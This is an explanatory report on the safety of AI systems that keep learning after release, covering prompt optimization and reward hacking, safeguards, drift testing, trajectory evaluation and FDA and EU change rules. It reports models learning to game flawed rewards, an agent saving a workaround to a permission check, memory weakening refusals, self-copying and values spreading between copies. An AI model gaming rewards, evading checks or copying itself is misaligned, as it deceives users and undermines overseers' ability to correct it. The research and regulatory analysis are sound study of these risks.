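
A developer can avoid some of this uncertainty by storing lessons as text. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (Biddulph and Carroll, 2026) compared weight training with GEPA, which repeatedly rewrites a model's instructions. In each round, a strong model reads a batch of answers with their rewards and proposes new instructions. GEPA keeps the new instructions as a candidate if they raise the average reward on the same batch.

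The researchers chose three tasks with flawed rewards. In the first, based on work by Williams and colleagues, the model earned reward for agreeing with delusional ideas, but only if the user's history showed uncritical trust in AI. In the second, the model had to link two words through common phrases and then list possible faults in its own answer. An AI judge read the whole response, so admitting a fault could lower the score. The third was a multiple-choice test in which half the questions came with a hint pointing to a wrong answer, and the model earned reward for choosing it.

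Models learned to cheat from these rewards whether training changed their weights or their instructions, but the instructions usually described the trick openly. In the word task, among models that cheated often, a monitor reading the instructions found the trick in 93% of cheating responses. A monitor reading the written reasoning of weight-trained models found it in 1%. The 93% comes from runs where the researchers told GEPA's strong model to look for ways to cheat. In the one run that led to frequent cheating without this request, the monitor found the trick in 32% of cheating responses.

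Readable instructions also let a developer remove a bad lesson and keep the rest. Biddulph and Carroll used a language model to edit the instructions. When they told it exactly which trick to look for in the word task, cheating fell from 47% to 25%. When they asked it to remove any exploitation of the scoring, cheating fell only to 43%. The editor had left in instructions such as "Do NOT include critique" because it had no information that users had asked for a critique. On the other two tasks, the general request worked about as well as the specific one. These results suggest that a reviewer needs to know what the system should be doing, even when its updates are readable.

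In two of the three tasks, no set of instructions fully matched the reward from weight training, but weight training needed roughly 20 to 160 times as many calls to the model. Text alone also came close in Mirtaheri and colleagues' experiment, where adding a trained adapter raised success by only about two percentage points.

Reading the instructions GEPA writes won't reveal all bad behaviour. A model that already tends to flatter people, for example, can do so without being told to. Biddulph and Carroll also saw rare cases in which instructions caused cheating without describing it. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) therefore recommends behavioural tests after any inspection of the text. Biddulph and Carroll studied only simple tricks and a single model, with 30 billion weights.

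The same applies to editable memory, because notes from harmless programming work were enough to weaken the refusals of Shao and colleagues' agent. But a filter for text memory can check what the agent retained, while a filter for weight training can check only the examples. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* argues that text is less safe than weights in one respect, because an agent that wanted to copy itself could copy its files without having to steal a model's weights.

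### Testing and restoring the updated system

Tests before each release catch large changes that somebody thought to measure. A fall in refusals from 99% to 54%, as in Shao and colleagues' agent, would show up in a few dozen test requests. Cursor runs automatic tests for this kind of regression in programming, but its staff had to monitor live use to notice that Composer was asking too many questions.

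Rare triggers are much harder to find. If a model misbehaves only after a cue that appears in one prompt in 10,000, a test with 1,000 ordinary prompts has a 90% chance of not including it. The cue may also depend on months of saved memory. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* notes that a developer could invent a large memory for testing but would struggle to reproduce the chains of cause and effect that build up in real use.

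Passing a safety test also gives little assurance that a model will stay safe after its next update. Suppose a model's output is *u* × *v*. Copy A has *u* = 0 and *v* = 0, while copy B has *u* = 0 and *v* = 5. Both always output 0, so no test of their behaviour can tell them apart. An update that raises *u* by 0.1 leaves copy A's output at 0 but changes copy B's to 0.5. Real models are far more complicated, but they too can behave alike and respond differently to the same training. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) cites a 2026 paper by Bakman and colleagues whose title contains the general claim that "black-box evaluation cannot guarantee post-update alignment". Developers therefore have to repeat safety tests after every update.

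If a bad update gets through, the developer can restore an earlier checkpoint, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. A rollback works even if nobody understands the fault, but somebody has to notice the fault first. The rollback also discards anything useful the system has learned since the checkpoint, so more is lost the longer the fault goes unnoticed.

Restoring the weights may not remove everything the bad version left behind. Gong and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that finds a way around a permission check, saves the workaround as a skill and uses it in later work. A model trained on that work may learn the workaround, and deleting the original skill would not remove it from the model. The developer would need records of which notes, skills and models came from which version. Even then, a rollback can't retrieve an email the agent has already sent.

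### How the safeguards compare

| Safeguard | Channel | Evidence | Cost | Untested or weak conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screening data | Mainly weights | Reduced the effect of trolls, but harmful lessons still got through | Loses some honest but unusual feedback | Material spread over many harmless-looking messages |
| Evidence test for rules (LiSA) | Memory | Scored 0.917 with 20% false reports, against 0.818 without learning | About 2,700 tokens of processing per report | Coordinated false reports; live users |
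| Penalty on important weights | Weights | Harmful answers 45% after mathematics training, against 66% | More than half of the programming score | Poisoned data; many updates |
| Replaying safety examples (DER) | Weights | Harmful answers 0.5%, against 66% | One to three points on the customer's task; more refusals of harmless requests | Many updates; the largest models |
| Merging models | Weights | Harmful answers 16%, against 66% | Two to six points on the customer's task | Poisoned data; many updates |
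| Repeated character training | Weights | No direct test | Extra training; possible side effects | The whole procedure |
| Readable instructions | Context | Editing cut cheating from 47% to 25% in one task | Lower reward than weight training in two of three tasks | Complex tricks; other models |
| Tests before release | All | Catch large changes in behaviour that someone measures | Delay and computing time | Rare triggers; long memories |
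| Rollback | All, if the developer saved each one | OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o took about a day once it had begun | Every lesson since the checkpoint | Lessons already copied elsewhere |

A careful developer would combine several of these safeguards, but their failures are unlikely to be independent. For example, training data that looks harmless can get past a filter and produce a model that misbehaves only after a rare cue, which a release test would probably miss too. Two safeguards that each missed 10% of harmful updates would together miss only 1% if their failures were independent, but when they miss the same updates, the second adds much less. The experiments on LiSA, replay and readable instructions didn't measure how much the failures of these safeguards overlap.

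## Testing and regulating a system that changes after release

Most safety tests take place once, before release, so they can't reveal a fault that the system learns later.

### When a test result expires

According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, an outside evaluator usually receives a model, tests it and writes a report before the developer releases the model. The report stays accurate as long as users get the model that the evaluator tested. If the model learns from its users, it keeps changing after release, and the report soon describes a version that nobody uses any more.

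Its example is an imaginary coding assistant, CodeBot, which refuses to write malware when evaluators ask. After release, security researchers discuss software flaws with CodeBot, and it gets better at exploiting them. Programmers who object to a refusal usually have a good reason, so an assistant that learns from their satisfaction refuses less and less, even though nobody has attacked it. The mechanism is plausible, since Meta's reward model sometimes penalised correct refusals because users rarely reacted to them with hearts.

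Testing again after every update would solve the problem, but it would take a great deal of work. Chan (2026), in *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, imagines every company in the Fortune 500 with its own model, updated every minute. That would produce 720,000 versions a day, and at 1,000 test questions per version, somebody would have to score 720 million answers a day. Chan also warns that models might adapt to tests that developers repeat, especially if the results feed into learning. A developer can test a copy with learning switched off, but choosing among many versions by their test results can still let a bad one pass by luck. If each bad version has a 5% chance of passing, a developer who tests 20 of them has a 64% chance that at least one passes.

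The objection is strongest when a model's weights can change without limit between tests, because an old result is then no reliable guide to the current model. It is weaker when the weights stay fixed and only a text memory grows. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative excludes memory from its objection, arguing that a developer can delete a harmful document but can't reliably remove a harmful pattern from weights.

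That exemption is too generous. Shao and colleagues' coding agent became far less likely to refuse malicious requests once it had a memory, so a test with an empty memory would have badly overstated its safety. Memory is still easier to handle, because a developer can copy it, test the model with it, and delete it to restore the system that passed.

The big consumer assistants mostly fit the weaker case today. The objection applies to Cursor's Composer only to the extent that the automatic tests on each checkpoint miss something, which they sometimes do.

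Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that even if a model learns nothing after release, users can obtain abilities that its developer never tested by giving it new tools, more computing time or restricted data. They expect continual learning to add to this problem, and recommend monitoring after release and rules for the companies and wider systems that use a model.

Chan suggests some checks that take less work. One is metamorphic testing, which compares a system's answers with each other instead of with a known right answer. For example, traffic laws may change, but a self-driving car should always obey them in the same way by day and by night. Similarly, an assistant should decline to forge a receipt whether its memory is empty or holds a year of notes about the user. This testing takes less work because nobody has to keep an answer key up to date, but an assistant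 that forges the receipt in both cases would pass. Chan notes that researchers have not yet applied such checks to continual learning, and doubts that the checks would be enough.

### How a system's values might change

Tests check for changes in behaviour, but some researchers worry that a system's goals could change. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* describes three ways this could happen.

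One risk is training on work that nobody selected with safety in mind. Before release, a developer can remove tasks that teach bad habits and add material that teaches good ones, but after release the system learns to do well at whatever tasks customers need. An agent that negotiates prices all day might become more manipulative, as people in such jobs sometimes do. Jobs lasting weeks might also push an agent towards planning for distant goals, according to the essay, though this is more speculative.

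Another is reflection. An agent told to be helpful, honest and harmless will meet cases where these goals conflict, and may respond by ranking one above the others. It might also adopt a simpler principle that seems to explain all its values. The essay compares this with people who start from ordinary moral intuitions and become utilitarians, who hold that total welfare is what matters. Some developers encourage reflection. Anthropic, for instance, hopes that Claude will examine its values and come to endorse them. An agent that learns could save its conclusions and act on them for months.

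Values might also spread between copies of a model through shared memory or shared weight updates. The essay cites Alex Mallen's argument that values favouring long-term influence are especially likely to spread, because they give an agent a reason to pass them on. This is a reasonable argument about selection, but a note in shared memory also has to survive deletion and be loaded again, and an agent's wish to spread it is only one influence on whether that happens.

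The evidence for these steps is uneven:

| Step | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Ordinary tasks and feedback can teach harmful habits | Experiments, including those on manipulation and on agents' memories; some live products |
| Agents will reflect on their main goals | Conjecture; 8 of 9 researchers in a small survey expect it |
| Reflection will change those goals significantly | Conjecture; 3 of 7 expect it in early, very powerful agents |
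| Lessons can pass between models through memory | Experiments; Mistral Large did much better at banking tasks with a memory built by Claude |
| Values will spread in the same way | Mostly conjecture; there are reports of chatbot personas spreading through users who share prompts |

The survey *Perspectives on continual learning* had so few respondents that its figures mainly show disagreement. Geng and colleagues' debates changed both what models said and what they did, which is some indirect evidence about reflection. But those changes took place within one conversation, and the experiment didn't test whether a model would revise its own goals and keep the revision.

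The essay also describes ways that learning in use could make agents easier to oversee and correct. If an agent keeps its memory in ordinary language, a monitor can read its conclusions as well as its actions. An agent that remembers its past actions could also explain them better, provided it is honest. Correction could be faster, because a developer who sees a new kind of mistake could retrain the agent at once instead of adding another instruction to its prompt. But the essay acknowledges that a method that teaches new skills efficiently might not teach good values equally well. It suggests that stronger character training might keep reflection from overturning an assistant's values, but neither this nor the daily character training it proposes has been tested.

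According to the essay, companies are somewhat unlikely to release agents whose updates are both unlimited and unreadable. They might use such agents internally and give the public tested snapshots. The strongest form of the snapshot objection would then apply to the systems that are hardest for outsiders to examine.

### Evaluating a trajectory

Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues propose in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* that evaluators study how a system's behaviour develops over time. They treat its weights, memory and current conversation as its state. A frozen system's state never changes, so one set of tests can describe it, but each user's copy of a learning system may develop differently. The full state is too complicated to compare across systems, so evaluators would track a behavioural profile of what the system can do and what it tends to do, such as how often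 it refuses requests.

The proposal has two parts. In the first, before release, evaluators run many copies of the system through long series of sessions in a sandbox, a controlled environment with simulated users. Some users behave normally and others try to corrupt the system. At regular intervals the evaluators suspend learning, run their tests and record the profile. This shows them which profiles the system can develop and how often it develops each one.

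They then use those records to train a monitor. The monitor takes a system's current state and its next few interactions, and predicts the system's future profile with a measure of uncertainty. After release, the developer could pause learning when the monitor predicts problematic behaviour, before that behaviour appears. Bigelow and colleagues' formula for predicting when a persona takes over a conversation is a small example of this kind of forecasting.

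Pacchiardi and colleagues see two problems that could make this plan fail. The first is sensitivity to small differences, familiar from weather forecasting. Suppose two copies of an assistant start 0.001 apart on a scale where 1 is the difference between refusing a dangerous request and helping with it. If the gap doubles every session, it reaches about 1 after ten sessions. Measuring the starting point a thousand times more precisely would extend the forecast by only ten sessions.

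The second obstacle is that a system may have several possible end states, called attractors, and its starting point or early experience determines which one it reaches. Let *x* measure how readily an assistant voices doubts to its user, from −1 (never) to 1 (whenever it has them), and suppose that each week of feedback changes it to

1.5x − 0.5x³

After eight weeks, an assistant that starts at 0.1 reaches 0.998, while one that starts at −0.1 reaches −0.998. An evaluator who starts every simulation at 0.1 or above will conclude that the assistant always learns to speak up.

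Evaluators need only one pair of diverging copies to demonstrate sensitivity and one bad path to show that a bad end state is possible, but they can't rule out either with any number of good paths. If 300 randomly chosen simulated users all produce a safe assistant, an evaluator can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such users would produce an unsafe one. In a product with 100 million users, 1% is a million people. The estimate also assumes that simulated users behave like real ones.

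It is still unclear whether real systems have these problems. Shao and colleagues' refund agent changed suddenly after 50 stable rounds, and in Paula and colleagues' experiment, Gemma's final accuracy depended on the order of its tasks. Both results show that a learner's history matters, but neither establishes chaos or separate end states. Pacchiardi and colleagues report no experiments of their own. They want evaluators to measure how often the obstacles occur, starting with today's memory systems.

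They also suggest designing systems that are easier to forecast, for example with contractive updates, which bring copies closer together whenever they receive the same inputs. In the theory of performative prediction, the same property made repeated retraining converge. But if every update halves the difference between two copies, it also halves the effect of anything only one of them learned earlier. After ten updates, less than a thousandth of that effect remains. This helps if the system had learned to flatter the user, but it is harmful if the system had learned about the user's nut allergy. A developer could instead limit how much a system learns before its next test, or pause learning when forecasts become unreliable.

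### Measuring drift

A monitor or regulator also needs to know whether a measured change is real, because models answer the same question differently from one run to the next and AI judges make mistakes. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, calibrates a safety test as one would a laboratory scale, by running it on an unchanged model and on models changed by known amounts.

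An unchanged model answered every question twice. The main test had 30 questions on self-interest, each in six wordings, about whether the model would decline resources or powers that its task didn't require. The two sets of answers typically differed by about three percentage points. Across 40 such comparisons, the 95% confidence interval for the difference excluded zero twice, as often as expected by chance.

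For the known weights, Kaplan fine-tuned models on 6,000 answers to medical questions and varied the share that was subtly harmful. The table shows how much Qwen3.5-9B's share of acceptable answers about self-interest differed, in percentage points, from that of a copy trained only on correct advice. The model can reason in writing before it answers, and Kaplan tested it with this setting on and off.

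| Harmful share of training data | Change with reasoning on | Change with reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 |

A model trained on data that was three-quarters harmful advice looked normal with reasoning on but was 30 points worse with it off. Users and companies often shorten or disable reasoning to save time and money, so a developer who tests only the default setting could approve a model that fails as soon as a customer changes it. The reasoning usually looked well aligned, so deliberate deception doesn't seem to explain the gap. A possible explanation is that the training examples contained no reasoning and so mainly changed the model's direct answers.

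The test is less sensitive when the model's answers vary more. With reasoning on, it could reliably detect a change of about three points. With reasoning off, it could reliably detect only changes of at least roughly 6.5 to 9 points, so the 4.7-point fall in the table could be noise. Most of the noise came from randomness in the model's answers, so adding questions helps more than finding a better judge. But precision improves only with the square root of the number of questions, so detecting a one-point change with reasoning on would take about 300 questions instead of 30 for this one trait.

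A single overall score can miss even a large change. In a preliminary test of seven traits, the model trained entirely on harmful advice scored 2.6 points lower overall, which was within the noise. But its score fell by about 18 points on self-interest and about 16 on accepting human oversight. The overall score weights the seven traits equally, so a change in one trait moves it by only a seventh as much, and improvements in other traits can cancel that out. The preliminary test had only about 25 prompts per trait, and the fall in accepting oversight was borderline, so Kaplan wrote new questions for both traits. With reasoning on, the self-interest score fell again, by 12 points, but the oversight result was too weak to rely on.

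Training Qwen on correct medical answers also lowered its refusal rate for harmful requests, by 31 percentage points with reasoning off. This comparison was exploratory and used only 35 requests, but it fits Qi and colleagues' finding that harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals. A developer should therefore compare an updated model with the released version, to measure the total change, and with a copy trained on ordinary data, to measure what the suspect data added.

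The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative hopes that evaluators will eventually catch damage before it shows in a model's behaviour by inspecting the internal mechanisms that produce refusals. Kaplan's results partly support this idea. Readings of Qwen's internal activity changed steadily as the harmful share of the training data grew, even when the answers it gave with reasoning turned on did not. However, training on correct advice moved the power-seeking reading about twice as far as adding harmful content then did. A change in the reading could therefore be a reason to test further, but it would not prove harm.

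Kaplan tested two small models after single rounds of deliberate fine-tuning, not a system that had learned from months of use. The questions also looked like tests, so a model could have recognised them and behaved better than usual. Kaplan found no sign that this affected the results, but did not test a model that hides its drift on purpose.

### Approving a device's changes in advance

Regulators of medical devices already have a procedure for software that changes after approval. In the United States, a manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) with its application to sell a device. According to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a plan should describe the intended changes, the methods for developing, testing and introducing them, and their likely impact. If the FDA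 accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without submitting a new application for each.

Suppose a company sells software that flags possible bleeding in brain scans. Its plan might look like this (the figures are invented):

- **Change:** retrain the model every three months on scans from more hospitals, without altering its purpose.
- **Method:** test each version on 2,000 scans kept out of training. It must find at least 92% of bleeds and correctly clear at least 90% of healthy scans, on every brand of scanner.
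- **Impact:** explain what a missed bleed or a false alarm would mean for patients, and how the company would restore the previous version.

In spring, the new version finds 94% of bleeds and clears 91% of healthy scans, and its results are above the limits for every scanner brand, so the company installs it. In summer, the next version scores 95% and 88%, so the company keeps the spring version even though the summer one finds more bleeds. In autumn, the company wants the software to detect tumours as well. The plan doesn't cover that, so the company needs a new submission. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) confirms that some modifications still require a new submission.

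The FDA published a version of this guidance in December 2024 and the final text on 18 August 2025, according to the National Law Review's *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP* (2025). The guidance makes recommendations and, as the law firm Knobbe Martens notes, does not create legally enforceable duties.

This kind of plan addresses the snapshot objection well for the brain-scan software. The FDA reviews the first version and how the product will change, and every later version must pass a test before doctors use it. This works because the software has one purpose, experts can establish the right answer for each scan, and three months leave time for testing.

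### What European law says about systems that learn

The European Union's AI Act takes a similar approach to "high-risk" systems, which include some medical devices and software for recruitment, education and policing. A provider must assess a high-risk system against the Act's requirements before putting it on the market. If somebody later makes a "substantial modification", the system counts as new and needs another assessment. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), explains the relevant articles. CERRE's series of papers received support or input from members including Apple and Microsoft.

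The EU AI Act defines a modification as substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial assessment and it either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or changes the system's intended purpose (Article 3(23)). Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that continues to learn are not substantial if the provider fixed them in advance, assessed them at the start and described them in the technical documentation. A system can therefore learn from users without a new assessment if it stays within the limits the provider declared.

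These rules are law, but providers do not yet have to meet the main high-risk requirements. The AI Act entered into force in August 2024. The European Union amended it in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), citing delays in technical standards and in setting up national authorities. According to CERRE, the high-risk requirements will now apply from late 2027 or 2028, depending on the system. In June 2026 the EU's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on what counts as a substantial modification.

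CERRE's hospital example shows a gap in advance plans. One system estimates how risky an operation is for each patient. A second uses that estimate to advise on anaesthetic doses, and a third uses it to decide how soon to raise an alarm after surgery. The maker of the first system retrains it on data from more patients, as its plan allows, and its estimates for elderly patients improve. But the other two makers tested their products with the old estimates. If the new estimates are lower for some patients, the alarm system will wait longer before alerting a nurse, although nobody has changed it. The hospital's combined system has then become less safe, even though each product may have complied with its own rules.

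The protection an advance plan gives people also depends on how broad the plan is. CERRE notes that providers can choose the scope of their first assessment. A regulator can check a plan to "retrain quarterly and keep sensitivity above 92%", but a plan to "adapt to users' preferences" would cover almost anything an assistant might learn to do, including flattering users.

### Would either system work for a general assistant?

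The FDA's plans apply to medical devices, and the AI Act's rule on substantial modifications applies to high-risk systems, so neither covers a general-purpose assistant as such. Providers of general-purpose models have other duties under the AI Act, and Goemans and colleagues note that the Act's code of practice calls for monitoring after release. But as CERRE points out, a general-purpose system usually has no initial assessment for a specific purpose, so there is no approved baseline for judging later versions.

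A developer could still write a change plan voluntarily. For shared weights that change in batches, as Composer's do, the plan might allow updates based on coding feedback and require every checkpoint's refusal rate to stay within two percentage points of the released model's, with reasoning on and off. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposes something similar, with limits on drift, automatic retesting and logs of what the model learned. The harmful-request test in Kaplan's work had 35 questions and could reliably detect only changes of about 11 to 23 points. Enforcing a two-point limit would take at least 1,000 questions, and several thousand in the noisier cases.

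Personal memory is harder to cover because each user's is different and the developer can test only a sample. A plan could restrict what the memory stores, such as by allowing notes about layout and tone but not about when to skip a safety check. As the refund agent shows, such a rule can fail because a note that looks like an ordinary observation about customers can still lead to bad decisions.

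An assistant's purpose can also change without anyone deciding to change it. Under Article 25 of the AI Act, a company that turns a general assistant into a tool for ranking job applicants becomes the provider of a high-risk system, with the duties that follow. CERRE finds it less clear what happens when staff merely ask the assistant to summarise and compare CVs, and considers the article poorly suited to agents that take up such tasks on their own. The freelance designer's assistant might start by sorting email, learn which messages the designer answers first, and apply the same preferences to emails about an internship. It would then be ranking job applicants, although the designer never chose to use it for recruitment and nobody had assessed it for that purpose.
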